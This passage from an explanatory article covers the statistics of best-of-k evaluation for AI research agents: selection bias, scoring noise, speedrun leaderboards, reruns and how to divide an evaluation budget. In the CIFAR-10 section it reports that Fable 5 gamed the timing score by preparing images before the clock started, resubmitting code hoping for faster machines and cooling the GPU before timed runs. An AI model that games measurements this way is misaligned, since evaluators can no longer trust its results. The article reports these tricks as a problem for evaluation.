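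In a real evaluation, the attempt variation isn't known in advance, so the evaluator has to estimate it by subtracting the variance of the scoring noise from the variance of the measured scores. This takes more attempts than most evaluations have. If five attempts have a measured standard deviation of 50, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 30 to 145. Scoring noise alone would produce a standard deviation of 40, which is within that interval, so the five scores are consistent with no real variation between attempts.

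The calculation assumes that true quality and scoring errors are normally distributed and independent, and that every submission is equally noisy. Hu and Tang tested this kind of calculation on their self-rewriting instructions. With 16 test items, between 1% and 51% of the winner's measured lead was real, depending on the setting. The normal formula overestimated this share where a few rewrites had been disastrous. Disastrous rewrites widen the overall spread but are never close to first place, and the candidates near the top may be nearly equal.

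A rare breakthrough causes the opposite error. If most attempts save about 15 steps and one saves 250, scoring noise of 40 steps cannot explain the gap, so crediting only 36% of it would be a clear underestimate. Plotting the individual scores before applying the formula helps catch such cases.

### Who chooses the best attempt

Somebody has to decide which of the k submissions is the best, and how well they can do so depends on the score they are allowed to see. Under the same normal assumptions,

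true lead of the chosen submission = κ × s × r

where κ is the same factor as before (1.03 for four attempts), s is the attempt variation and r is the correlation between the selection score and true quality. In the example r is 30/50, or 0.6. With a perfect selection score r is 1 and the lead is 31 steps. With a useless one, r is 0 and the chosen submission is no better than an average attempt, however large k is.

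Many benchmarks keep a hidden test set for grading. Picking the attempt with the highest hidden score gives a ceiling on what the k attempts can deliver, and if the test is noisy, the winning score will be somewhat above even that ceiling. A user with a new problem has no hidden answers and can only pick by a score that they or the agent can compute, usually on validation data set aside from the training data. The practical result is therefore the hidden score of the attempt picked this way.

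The distinction also applies to pass@k. In *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), agents enter 75 past Kaggle machine-learning competitions, and pass@k counts a competition as won if any of k attempts would have earned a medal on the hidden data. No one has to pick that attempt in advance. Within a single attempt, however, the agent had to choose among its solutions, and its running total of medals sometimes fell because the program managing the search replaced a medal-winning solution with one that only looked better.

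Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, measured the gap on 30 of those competitions. Their system keeps a population of solutions and repeatedly has agents improve or combine them. It uses 80% of the labelled data for training, 10% for guiding the search and 10% for choosing the final solution, and the agents never see the labels in the last two parts. After 24 hours, choosing by the hidden test score instead would have raised the system's percentile rank among the human entrants by about 4 points. Earlier work they cite, which used a less careful procedure, found that choosing by test score raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points.

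Most of that improvement seems to come from measuring every candidate the same way. When Hambardzumyan and colleagues let the agents make their own validation splits and report their own scores, the average rank was 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72. With fixed, hidden splits, it was 71.8 after 24 hours and 76.0 after 72. Choosing the final solution with the data that had guided the search worked nearly as well as using data the search had not touched, so they attribute the earlier trouble more to lucky splits and evaluation bugs than to memorised answers.

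Some tests let the agent see its official score as it works and then count its best attempt. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) instructs the agent to run the official grading script after every meaningful change. The script prints a combined score that includes hidden datasets, and the best submitted state counts. The result shows what the agent can achieve with feedback from the official grader.

The speedrun needs no such help, because its goal is a low loss on one public text. Anyone can score a submission on that text, and only noise can prevent a perfect choice. More scoring runs reduce that noise. Prime Intellect compares attempts after a day and continues the most promising one, which is harder to judge. In this case, r is the correlation between an attempt's first-day score and the score it would eventually have reached.

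### One long attempt or several short ones

Best-of-k uses k times the compute of a single attempt, so the fair comparison is with one attempt that runs k times as long. Which does better depends on how quickly the agent stops improving. Suppose an agent has eight days in total, and an attempt saves 100 steps on average after one day, 110 after two, 115 after four and 118 after eight. Attempt variation is 30 steps and scoring noise is 40, as before.

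| Split of eight days | Average attempt | Truly best attempt | Attempt chosen on one scoring run | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt of eight days | 118 | 118 | 118 | 118 |
| Two of four days | 115 | 132 | 125 | 143 |
| Four of two days | 110 | 141 | 129 | 161 |
| Eight of one day | 100 | 143 | 126 | 171 |

When selection is noisy, four two-day attempts produce the best code, but eight one-day attempts produce the highest reported score. An agent that keeps improving would reverse the ranking. If it saved an average of 50 steps after one day and 158 after eight, the true saving from the best of eight one-day attempts would be at most 93 steps, far less than from one eight-day attempt.

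*MLE-bench* provides a rough empirical comparison of several short attempts with one long one, though with OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of competitions with one 24-hour attempt, 11.8% with one 100-hour attempt and 17.0% with six 24-hour attempts (144 hours in total). Four 24-hour attempts would take 96 hours, almost as long as the 100-hour attempt. Each further attempt adds less to pass@k than the one before, so pass@4 must be on or above the straight line between the one-attempt and six-attempt scores, which makes it at least 13.7%. This is higher than 11.8%, but a similar score in the same study had a standard error of 2.0 points, and the short attempts also benefited from being selected by the hidden score.

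In the *AIRA2* experiments, independent attempts did badly over longer periods. One version of the system ran eight GPUs in parallel. Its agents started from scratch on every attempt, and the best solution was selected at the end.

| System | GPU-hours | Percentile rank |
|---|---|---|
| One GPU for 24 hours, building on earlier solutions | 24 | 56.8 |
| Eight GPUs for 3 hours, starting from scratch | 24 | 54.7 |
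| Eight GPUs for 3 hours, sharing solutions | 24 | 59.9 |
| One GPU for 72 hours, building on earlier solutions | 72 | 63.5 |
| Eight GPUs for 72 hours, starting from scratch | 576 | 65.2 |
| Eight GPUs for 72 hours, sharing solutions | 576 | 76.0 |

The standard errors are between 3 and 4 points, so the first three rows are effectively tied. The difference is clearer in the bottom half, where using eight times the compute of a single GPU raised the score by less than 2 points for independent attempts and by more than 12 for agents that shared their solutions.

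Hambardzumyan and colleagues also fitted a formula for the best split when agents share their work. The best number of agents grows with the square root of the budget, so with four times the GPU-hours, it is best to run twice as many agents for twice as long each. For 24 GPU-hours, the formula gives four agents for six hours with Google's Gemini 3.0 but two agents for twelve hours with Gemini 3.1, which improved quickly and then levelled off. They present this result as a property of their own system, and it doesn't apply to attempts that share nothing.

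A best-of-k score should therefore be reported with the total resources used, including those used on abandoned attempts. GPT-4o scored 17.0% with six attempts and OpenAI's stronger o1-preview scored 16.9% with one, so the models would look equally capable if only the percentages were reported. Elapsed time is worth reporting separately, because eight one-day attempts on eight machines finish in a day, which may be reason enough to prefer them when there is a deadline.

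### Why a few attempts say little about the upper tail

When k equals n, the number of attempts, the best-of-k estimate is the highest score, and the values of the lower scores don't affect it. For normally distributed scores with standard deviation σ, the highest of five has a standard deviation of 0.67σ, compared with 0.45σ for the mean of five.

Rare successes make this much worse. Suppose the attempt that saved 48 steps used an idea that the agent finds in one attempt out of ten. Then 59% of sets of five attempts would not include the idea. An evaluator with one of those sets might report a best-of-5 of about 20 steps, while another evaluator of the same agent, whose set included the idea, would report 48.

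The bootstrap, the usual way to put an interval around such an estimate, also fails. It redraws scores at random from the observed ones and recalculates the estimate each time, so it can never draw a score higher than the best observed. Tang and colleagues simulated sets of 50 training results and found that 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true expected maximum only about 70% of the time by k = 20.

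The biased formula can be better for ranking two methods. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, trained two text classifiers 100 times each, drew 15 to 30 results for each and checked how often the estimates put the worse classifier ahead. When k equalled n, the unbiased formula made this mistake more often than the biased ones because it relied entirely on the highest result. They recommend the older formula from *Show Your Work*. That formula is reasonable for ranking agents with equal numbers of attempts, but it would understate how much a user gains from k attempts. The choice matters less when k is well below n. Chan and colleagues, for instance, plotted pass@k only up to half their number of attempts.

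Estimating best-of-k for k larger than n requires an assumption about attempts that were never run. Walder and Karkhanis prove that no unbiased estimator of pass@k exists in this case. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) compared extrapolations with true values calculated from 10,000 samples and found that existing methods had large errors at large k. Its own method, which fits a curve to the success rates and samples some problems more than others, came closest. Such sampling is feasible for short answers but hardly feasible for attempts that each take a day on eight GPUs.

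Even a small extrapolation from five attempts can be clearly wrong. Fitting a normal curve to scores of 10, 12, 15, 20 and 48 steps (mean 21, standard deviation 15.6) gives a predicted best-of-10 of 45 steps, below the 48 the agent has already reached in five.

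## What published best and typical runs show about AI research ability

The step counts on Prime Intellect's leaderboard are best runs. The August 2026 experiment included 153 attempts by 18 models. For each pairing of a model with a harness (the program that lets the model act as an agent), the leaderboard shows the final result of one attempt, usually chosen from at least three after the first day. Eight of the entries, in training steps:

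| Model | After 24 hours | Final | Running time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3, first harness | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 |
| Kimi K3, second harness | 3,135 | 2,974 | 5.1 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 3,100 | 3,058 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 |

### Fable 5 and Opus 5 on the speedrun

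After 24 hours, Fable 5 led Opus 5 by 35 steps, less than the 54 steps that typically separated two attempts by the same model in the same harness. If 54 is the average difference and the scores follow a normal curve, single attempts have a standard deviation of 54/1.13, or 48 steps. The best of three attempts has a standard deviation of 36 steps, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of 51. Two equally good models would therefore be at least 35 steps apart after 24 hours about half the time.

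By the same arithmetic, the best of three attempts is on average 41 steps better than the mean, so a typical first day for Fable 5 probably ended near 3,050 steps, not 3,010. The correction grows with the number of attempts, which may have differed between models. The experiment averaged eight and a half attempts per model, though some attempts tested other harnesses or settings. The best of eight attempts is on average 68 steps better than the mean, so a model with eight attempts would have a best result averaging 27 steps better than that of an equally good model with three.

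By the end, Fable 5 led by 194 steps, but it had run three times as long. It saved 280 steps on the first day and another 284 over the next 7.7 days, or about 37 a day. Opus 5 saved 245 steps on the first day and 125 over the next 1.9 days, or about 66 a day. These rates show that Opus 5 was still improving quickly when it stopped, but not that it would have caught up, because progress slows as an attempt goes on. Some of the 194-step lead must come from Fable 5's extra time. There is also no equivalent of the 54-step figure for this stage, because the company continued only one attempt per pairing.

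Prime Intellect concedes that the benchmark has a lot of variance but argues that the results still separate the models into tiers. It compared each model's best attempt at equal hours, equal numbers of experiments and equal amounts of generated text, and Fable 5 and Opus 5 led in all three comparisons. The first-day scores also support this where the gaps are wide. Fable 5 was 224 steps ahead of GPT-5.5, more than four standard errors.

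Positions in the middle of the table are much less secure. GPT-5.6 Sol Pro was 80 steps ahead of Opus 4.8 after a day but finished 40 steps behind it, with a similar total running time. The two Kimi K3 entries finished 44 steps apart, and the one that ran longer did worse. Such reversals also raise doubts about choosing attempts after one day, since one the company dropped might have finished first.

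Some of the first-day spread probably reflects how much work each attempt got through. Two attempts by the same model were about 43 steps apart after 100 experiments and 40 after 300,000 tokens of output, compared with 54 after a day. None of the attempts, including the best, produced a fundamentally new method.

### One success in fifteen attempts

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) shows a wider gap between best and typical runs in a test of open-ended research. The test used five papers that leading conferences had singled out in 2025. The researchers removed each paper's new method from its code but left the older methods used for comparison. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 then had up to 12 hours, one GPU and $10 of model use to invent a better method. It made three attempts at each paper.

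The table gives scores as a fraction of the published method's score. The last column, calculated from the scores in the paper, shows the score the agent would have received by submitting the strongest older method unchanged.

| Task | Mean of three | Best of three | Strongest older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning new image classes without forgetting old ones | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Splitting materials-science text into tokens | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
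| Matching images with text | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Explaining predictions from time series | 0.64 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.83 |
| Average | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.95 |

Only one of the 15 attempts beat the older method, and on four of the five tasks even the best attempt was worse. With so few attempts, the 95% interval for the true success rate runs from 0.2% to 32%. The average best score of 0.76 therefore does not mean that the best attempts got three quarters of the way to the published methods.

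The agent's one success was on the time-series task, where the score averages two versions of a measure of how faithful an explanation is. The agent beat the published method on only one version, scoring 0.589 against 0.463. That gap is far too large to be scoring noise, since repeats of the published method had a standard deviation of only 0.007. On the other version, the agent scored 0.525, below both the published method (0.602) and the older one (0.573).

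Three attempts produced no valid score on the main task and count as zero in the means. If every attempt that failed to beat the older method instead counts as no gain, as on the speedrun, one attempt gained 11.5% and the other 14 gained nothing, so the average gain is less than 1%.

Garikaparthi and colleagues resumed the agent's best attempt at each task with another 12 hours and $10, but the results did not improve. When they told the agent the central idea of the published method, it still fell short of the older methods, which suggests that it was worse at carrying out ideas than at finding them. On the reinforcement-learning task, the agent understood the hint and planned a program to generate artificial training examples, but the program never generated any.

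Additional attempts might not have helped much either, because best-of-k rises quickly only if attempts differ, and the agent kept proposing similar methods. More than 20 attempts at the first task in the table all followed the same template under different names.

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so its success rate is out of date. Garikaparthi and colleagues also ran a newer model, GPT-5.2-Codex, with twice the time and money. It averaged 0.62, apparently with one attempt per task, which is well above GPT-5's mean of 0.39 but below GPT-5's best-of-three average of 0.76.

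The same choice affected the 2024 MLE-bench results, in which GPT-4o needed six attempts to match o1-preview's score from one. Agents such as AIRA2 have since scored much higher, but success at these competitions doesn't guarantee success at research. ML-Master, which Garikaparthi and colleagues describe as the leading system on MLE-bench, did poorly on their research tasks.

### An image-recognition record, scored 200 times

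Claude Fable 5 had a much higher hit rate in 2026 on a narrower task, the CIFAR-10 speedrun, which is to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy in the least time on one A100 GPU. Fable 5 started from the record program, which took 1.978 seconds. Its best result in five attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens, was 1.828 seconds, an improvement of 7.6%.

While working on that solution, the agent saw averages of only 4 to 16 runs. The evaluators then ran it 200 times, which makes the standard error of the average time about one fourteenth of a single run's standard deviation. Scoring noise therefore can't explain the improvement.

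Luck between attempts can't fully explain the 7.6% speedup. Four of the five attempts found some form of training on shrunken images first and full-size images later. This technique is common in contests on larger image collections but was absent from the public CIFAR-10 records. The fifth attempt missed the idea and achieved no real speedup. With four successes in five, the 95% interval for the true success rate is 28% to 99%, so finding the idea was not a rare accident. The 7.6% is still the best of five, and a typical attempt would probably gain less.

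The largest correction was for timing tricks, not noise. Fable 5 had improved on the record program by 22.0% according to the clock it worked with, but much of that gain came from preparing its training images before the clock started, resubmitting code in the hope of landing on a faster machine, and waiting 60 seconds before a timed run so that the GPU could cool. The evaluators had to find these tricks and either remove them or add back the time they hid. Rerunning the program would not have been enough, because preparing the images early saves time in every run.

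Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 failed to improve the record program, so the evaluators started them from an older, slower one. Both models then gained about 23% by the same clock, slightly more than Fable 5's 22%. But most of their gain came from shortening a training schedule that the evaluators had lengthened so that the starting code would reliably reach 94%. Comparing the two percentages would therefore wrongly rank the weaker models above Fable 5.

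### Gains that vanished when rerun

METR gave each of the six models it tested a single attempt at the clock-time speedrun, so nobody could select between attempts. Each agent could still select among its own results. Whenever an agent claimed progress, the evaluators therefore reran its solution at least 40 times.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress during their attempts, but in the reruns their final programs were no faster than the baseline. Opus 4.8 kept a speedup of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%. The changes that the contest's maintainer judged worth accepting accounted for roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. One rejected change stopped training as soon as the loss reached the target.

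These results show that the two newer models can find real improvements, but not that Opus 4.8 is better than GPT-5.5, because a second attempt by each could easily reverse a difference of half a percentage point.

AI developers run smaller tests of the same kind and describe them in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. According to Prime Intellect, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 Sol includes the clock-time speedrun, run on one H100 GPU for less than a day, and Anthropic's test has the agent optimize a model on a machine without GPUs. Those descriptions give the hardware but not the number of attempts. Readers need that number to compare a score with the leaderboard, because on the optimizer track the best of ten one-day attempts would be about 74 steps better than the average attempt.

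### What one success can prove

Evaluators disagree about which summary of a model's attempts to emphasize. Prime Intellect ranks models by their best attempts, while Garikaparthi and colleagues treat the gap between the best and average attempts as their main finding.

Best runs are easiest to justify reporting when the question is whether an agent can do something at all, because one genuine success answers that question and no number of failures can. A reader who saw only GPT-5's mean of 0.64 on the time-series task would not know that it had once beaten a published method.

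A model can also come close to showing an ability without showing it in any attempt. In one CIFAR-10 attempt, Opus 4.8 listed training on smaller images among its ideas. It then wrongly recalled that the fastest known programs already did something similar, and it never tested the idea. GPT-5.5 also considered the idea but didn't try it. A few dozen more attempts might well have included one that tested it, so these models' failure to beat the record is weak evidence about the limit of their ability.

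But the success has to be genuine, and false successes are concentrated among the best runs. If the METR evaluators had trusted the agents' own scores, they would have credited GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 with abilities neither had shown. Evidence that a capability exists should therefore include fresh reruns, the number of attempts and, as the CIFAR-10 test showed, an audit of the code. An agent that succeeds on average once in 15 attempts has a 97% chance of at least one success in 50, so a single success from an unknown number of attempts gives almost no information about the success rate.

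### Research pace and risk thresholds

Best runs also seem appropriate for decisions about risk, because an AI developer can make many attempts and keep only the successes, and has to discover a useful optimizer only once. An assessor who looked only at typical ResearchGym attempts would conclude that the agent contributes nothing, even though one of its fifteen attempts produced an improvement.

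Some thresholds, however, depend on how often such successes occur. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI) describes a threshold Anthropic has set for itself, which it would reach when its AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. A single best run can't show that Anthropic has reached this threshold, because a lab's pace depends on how many improvements it finds in a year and how much computing and staff time each one takes.

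METR based its estimate for Anthropic on a different kind of evidence, the company's internal data, which it examined for 11 weeks. It concluded that as of October 2026 Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. According to 80,000 Hours, a main piece of evidence was the trend in test scores across all of Anthropic's models, including three unreleased ones. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

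A best run is more useful as an early warning. If an agent completes a task once in 15 attempts, a somewhat better model may soon complete it routinely, and a developer would want safeguards ready before then. The typical run and its cost are better evidence of how much research is already speeding up.

### Cheap checks and unsupervised work

A low success rate matters less when successes are easy to recognise. GPT-5's attempts on ResearchGym cost an average of $4.31 in model time on the main task. Fifteen attempts come to about $65, plus at most 180 GPU-hours, and a grading script automatically identifies the successful one. That could be worth the money for someone who wants a better method and doesn't mind 14 failures. On the CIFAR-10 speedrun, 200 runs take about six minutes of training.

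Many research tasks have no such script. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI. METR's researchers judged the designs and found none useful, so the best and typical results were both zero. More attempts would have given the researchers more designs to read. On tasks of this kind, best-of-k overstates what a user can get unless it accounts for the work of finding the best attempt.

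A script that takes little compute to run may also be easy to exploit. If the CIFAR-10 evaluators had simply picked the attempt with the fastest measured time, they would have rewarded tricks as well as ideas, and more attempts would have given more chances to find a new trick. In several attempts, Fable 5 turned to such tricks right after receiving an automatic message to keep improving, so long attempts with a standing instruction to beat the best score may be especially prone to them.

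When nobody checks the work, the typical run matters more than the best one. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated how often the company's coding agents complete internal research tasks on their own. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users.

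Errors also compound when each task relies on the one before. An agent with an independent 46% chance of success on each task would complete five in a row without review only 2% of the time. Even at 79% per task, it would do so less than a third of the time.

These typical rates have risen fast, which is strong evidence against the view that AI research results are mostly lucky runs. The best-known measure of progress is also based on typical performance. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate each model's time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled person if the model succeeds at it in half of its single attempts. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. By November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers. Scoring the best of k attempts would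 give longer horizons.

Cost is the other reason to look at typical runs. In METR's speedrun test, a rough estimate put the cost of human work at $2,500 for each 1% of speedup. By that estimate, Opus 4.8's 1.5% speedup would have cost about $3,750 in human work, while the agent's attempt had a budget of $10,000. Running four attempts to get a better best score would cost up to $40,000. Most of the money went on GPUs, which the agents used wastefully, so a better harness could make runs much cheaper.

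### A fair comparison with people

A comparison between AI and people can use either the best or the typical result for each side, and published comparisons often use the best for one and the typical for the other. The human record on the optimizer track, 2,600 steps, is the best result from a whole community, and the number of failed attempts is unknown. The claim that Fable 5 closed 81.7% of the gap to that record therefore compares the best of a few attempts with the best of an unknown number.

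The mismatch can also favour the agents. In the May experiment, Prime Intellect's agents set a record of 2,930 steps, 60 fewer than the human baseline of 2,990, after about 10,000 training runs. Few people working in their spare time could do that many. Two leading contributors to the clock-time speedrun, with 25 records between them, each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs in total. They often experimented on a single GPU, while METR gave each agent 32 GPUs.

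Comparisons between agents and people just as often involve unequal time. Prime Intellect mentions a test by the company Intology, in which agents with about 2.7 days on eight GPUs recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress on the speedrun. The agents had under 2% of the calendar time, but they ran continuously, while the people were not working on it all day. Without a common unit of effort, these percentages don't show whether the agents or the people are better.

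Progress can be measured per hour of work. The two leading contributors estimated that six of their records took a total of 142 hours and cut the training time by 9.8%, or about 1% for every 14 hours. At that rate, they would gain nearly 3% in a 40-hour week, about twice what Opus 4.8 gained in five days of continuous work. But they are among the most successful people in the contest, and they were describing work that succeeded. Their estimates include time spent on dead ends on the way to a record, but not the hours of people who never set one.

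The conclusion is sensitive to this selection. If human work costs $2,500 per 1% of speedup, Opus 4.8 keeps pace with people up to a budget of about $3,300. If the cost were $10,000 after including all unsuccessful effort, that budget would rise to $14,400.

METR's time horizons have a similar problem. The original analysis measures a task's length by the average time of the people who completed it. This leaves out failed human attempts, whereas an agent's failures lower its success rate. Suppose three people finish a task in 4, 5 and 6 hours and two others give up after 8 hours each. The successful attempts average 5 hours, but the group worked for 31 hours in total, or more than 10 hours per solution. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting failed human attempts raises the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. The estimated speed of progress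 hardly changes, because the correction affects old and new models alike.

A comparison that applies the same selection rule to both sides can still give different answers depending on the rule. In an invented example, five people and five agent attempts each get eight hours on the same task with the same GPUs. The people save 100 steps on average with a standard deviation of 30, and the agent saves 80 with a standard deviation of 60.

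| Comparison | People | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average against average | 100 | 80 |
| Expected best of five against expected best of five | 135 | 150 |
| Average person against the agent's best of five | 100 | 150 |
| Best of five people against the average attempt | 135 | 80 |

The first two rows are fair comparisons, but one favors the person and the other favors the agent because the agent is less consistent. A manager who will assign the task once should prefer a person, while one who can pay for five tries and check them all should prefer the agent. Of the last two rows, one is unfair to the person and the other is unfair to the agent.

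Even the second row leaves out the single long attempt, which both people and agents could make instead. A claim about equal total time therefore has to include one 40-hour attempt by a person and one by an agent. An hour of an agent's time can also contain far more work than an hour of a person's, because one attempt may run many experiments and copies of the model at once.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study that avoids several of these problems by comparing two groups of people. The researchers randomly assigned participants either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, so neither group was chosen for its success. All participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The equal hours kept human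 effort the same but do not guarantee equal computing, since an agent can keep running experiments while its user is away.

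## Planning the runs and reporting the result

An evaluator with a fixed budget can avoid most of these unfair comparisons by planning before the first attempt. The steps, in order, are to state the claim, run a small pilot, estimate each source of variation, divide the budget, fix the selection rule, run the attempts, and report the result.

### From the claim to a pilot

The claim determines what to repeat. "This code beats the baseline" needs more scoring runs of one submission, "this agent usually saves 30 steps on this task" needs more attempts, and "this agent is good at optimizer research" needs more tasks. A claim that one agent beats another also needs a size, preferably the smallest gap that would change somebody's decision. For an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level,

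attempts for each agent ≈ 16 × SD² / gap²

where SD is the standard deviation of scores between attempts. After a day on the speedrun, single attempts had a standard deviation of about 48 steps, so confirming a 35-step gap like the one between Fable 5 and Opus 5 would take about 30 attempts by each model.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) show in *Identical Runs, Different Results* that smaller comparisons often pick the wrong winner. They tested six pairings of an agent program with a language model, running each 52 times on the task of improving a script that trains a model to predict late flights. The score was the chance that the trained model ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Scores from the same pairing typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. When two agent programs using the same language model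 were compared on three attempts each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

A pilot is a small version of the experiment, for example four attempts with three scoring runs each. It has to vary everything that the main runs will vary. On their hardest web-browsing task, Sahu and Pandey measured a standard deviation of 0.36 when they collected new training data for each draw, but 0.18 when they drew subsamples from one batch. Three of the ten runs on new data failed almost completely, compared with none of the 24 on subsamples.

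The scoring variance is the variance among scoring runs of one submission, averaged over the submissions. As before, the evaluator subtracts it to find the attempt variance, but each submission's average contains only 1/m of it:

attempt variance = variance of the submissions' averages − scoring variance / m

where m is the number of scoring runs per submission. If single scoring runs have a standard deviation of 40 steps and the four averages have one of 38, the attempt variation is √(38² − 40²/3), or 30 steps.

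Four attempts give only a rough estimate, and they can agree by chance. In *CRAX* (2026), a set of reinforcement-learning tests, the confidence interval on two tasks was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three happened to agree. *Agentic RAG Evaluation* (Ning, Li and Kong, 2026) compared two ways for a language model to search the web before answering a question. Differences between searches seemed to account for 16.5% of the variance with two searches per question, and 55% with five searches on the same questions. A rough estimate is still enough for dividing the budget.

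### Attempts or scoring runs

With n attempts and m scoring runs of each submission, the mean score on one task has

variance of the mean = attempt variance / n + scoring variance / (n × m)

More scoring runs shrink only the second term, while more attempts shrink both but cost more. Write a and e for the standard deviations of the attempts and the scoring runs, A for the cost of an attempt and R for the cost of a scoring run. A budget B pays for n = B / (A + mR) attempts, which gives

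variance of the mean = (a² + e²/m) × (A + mR) / B

Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on m. One is a²Rm, which grows with m, and the other is e²A/m, which shrinks. Their product doesn't depend on m, so their sum is smallest when they are equal:

m = (e / a) × √(A / R)

Suppose the scoring SD is 40 steps and the attempt SD is 30. The evaluator has 260 GPU-hours, an attempt takes 18, and a scoring run takes 2. An attempt therefore takes nine times as much compute as a scoring run, so m is (40/30) × √9, or 4.

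| Scoring runs per attempt | Attempts | Standard error of the mean (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 13.9 |
| 2 | 11 | 12.4 |
| 4 | 10 | 11.4 |
| 8 | 7 | 12.5 |
| 16 | 5 | 14.1 |

Choosing half or twice the best m makes the standard error only about a tenth larger, which is why a rough pilot will do.

On the real speedrun, a day-long attempt takes 192 GPU-hours and a scoring run about 1.4. With a scoring SD of 37 steps and an attempt SD of 48, the formula gives m = 9, so Prime Intellect's eight-run check is close to the best choice. On the flight task, by contrast, retraining a finished script changed its score by only about 0.0002, about a fiftieth of the variation between attempts. One scoring run is therefore enough unless an attempt takes nearly 3,000 times as much compute as a scoring run. A few submissions still need a second run to measure the scoring noise.

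### Why more seeds cannot repair a small task set

With T tasks and n attempts at each, the formula gains a term for differences between tasks:

variance of the mean = task variance / T + attempt variance / (T × n) + scoring variance / (T × n × m)

The first term contains neither n nor m. Suppose the improvement over the baseline has a standard deviation of 6 percentage points between tasks, 3 between attempts and 4 between scoring runs. The compute requirements and the 260 GPU-hours are as before, with four scoring runs per attempt.

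| Tasks | Attempts at each | Standard error of the mean (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6.1 |
| 2 | 5 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.2 |

With five tasks, even unlimited attempts and scoring runs would reduce the standard error only from 2.9 to 2.7 points. The tasks also have to differ in kind, unlike the 19 versions of the speedrun that Zhao and colleagues used.

Ning and colleagues tested this trade-off by spending almost the same number of tokens in three ways. The standard error was 1.54 points with 174 questions, two searches per question and five answers per search. It was 1.18 points with 298 questions, three searches and one answer, and 1.03 points with 446 questions, two searches and one answer. The advantage was less certain in money, because more questions also require more paid searches. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16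 models five times on each of 99 programming problems and calculated that even unlimited repeats would narrow the typical model's confidence interval by only 14%.

Those studies could draw on large stocks of existing questions. A research task can take weeks to build and check, which makes several attempts at each one worthwhile. If t is the standard deviation between tasks and C the cost of adding one, the same algebra gives

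attempts per task = (a / t) × √(C / A)

If adding a new task takes as many resources as 16 attempts, the best number of attempts per task in the example is (3/6) × 4, or two. Zhou and colleagues derive the equivalent formula for repeated answers to programming problems.

When no more tasks are available, the evaluator can still make a precise claim about the existing ones. Results may vary more on some tasks than on others, and those tasks deserve more attempts. *Position* (2025) proposes running a small pilot on every question, then dividing the remaining budget in proportion to the estimated standard deviations. For example, if two tasks have standard deviations of 10 and 40 steps, giving them two and eight attempts makes the standard error of the average 7.9 steps, compared with 9.2 for an equal split. But a three-attempt pilot can easily make a noisy task look quiet, so every task should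 keep a minimum number of attempts.

### The XLand-MiniGrid audit

A crossed design pairs every level of one factor with every level of another, such as every training seed with every task. A crossed random-effects model then treats each score as a sum of random contributions and estimates the variance of each. *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) gives a worked example from October 2026. The audit compares two small neural networks, one with memory and one without, in XLand-MiniGrid, a set of simulated grid worlds. Each network sees only the squares in front of it and has 32 steps to find and pick up a red ball.

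Reveron-Fonseca trained both networks on the same 30 seeds, tested all 60 on the same 64 maps, and then repeated each test three times with new random choices of action. The model is

result = overall mean + seed + map + (seed × map) + evaluation noise

The seed term covers trained networks that do well on every map, and the map term covers maps that are hard for every network. The seed × map term covers maps that suit one trained network but not another. Evaluation noise is the variation in results when the same trained network replays the same map. The third column below converts the memory-free network's variances into percentage points of success rate, for one trained network playing each of the 64 maps once.

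| Source | Variance per game | SD of the success rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.0032 | 5.7 |
| Map | 0.0911 | 3.8 |
| Seed × map | 0.0184 | 1.7 |
| Evaluation noise | 0.1313 | 4.5 |

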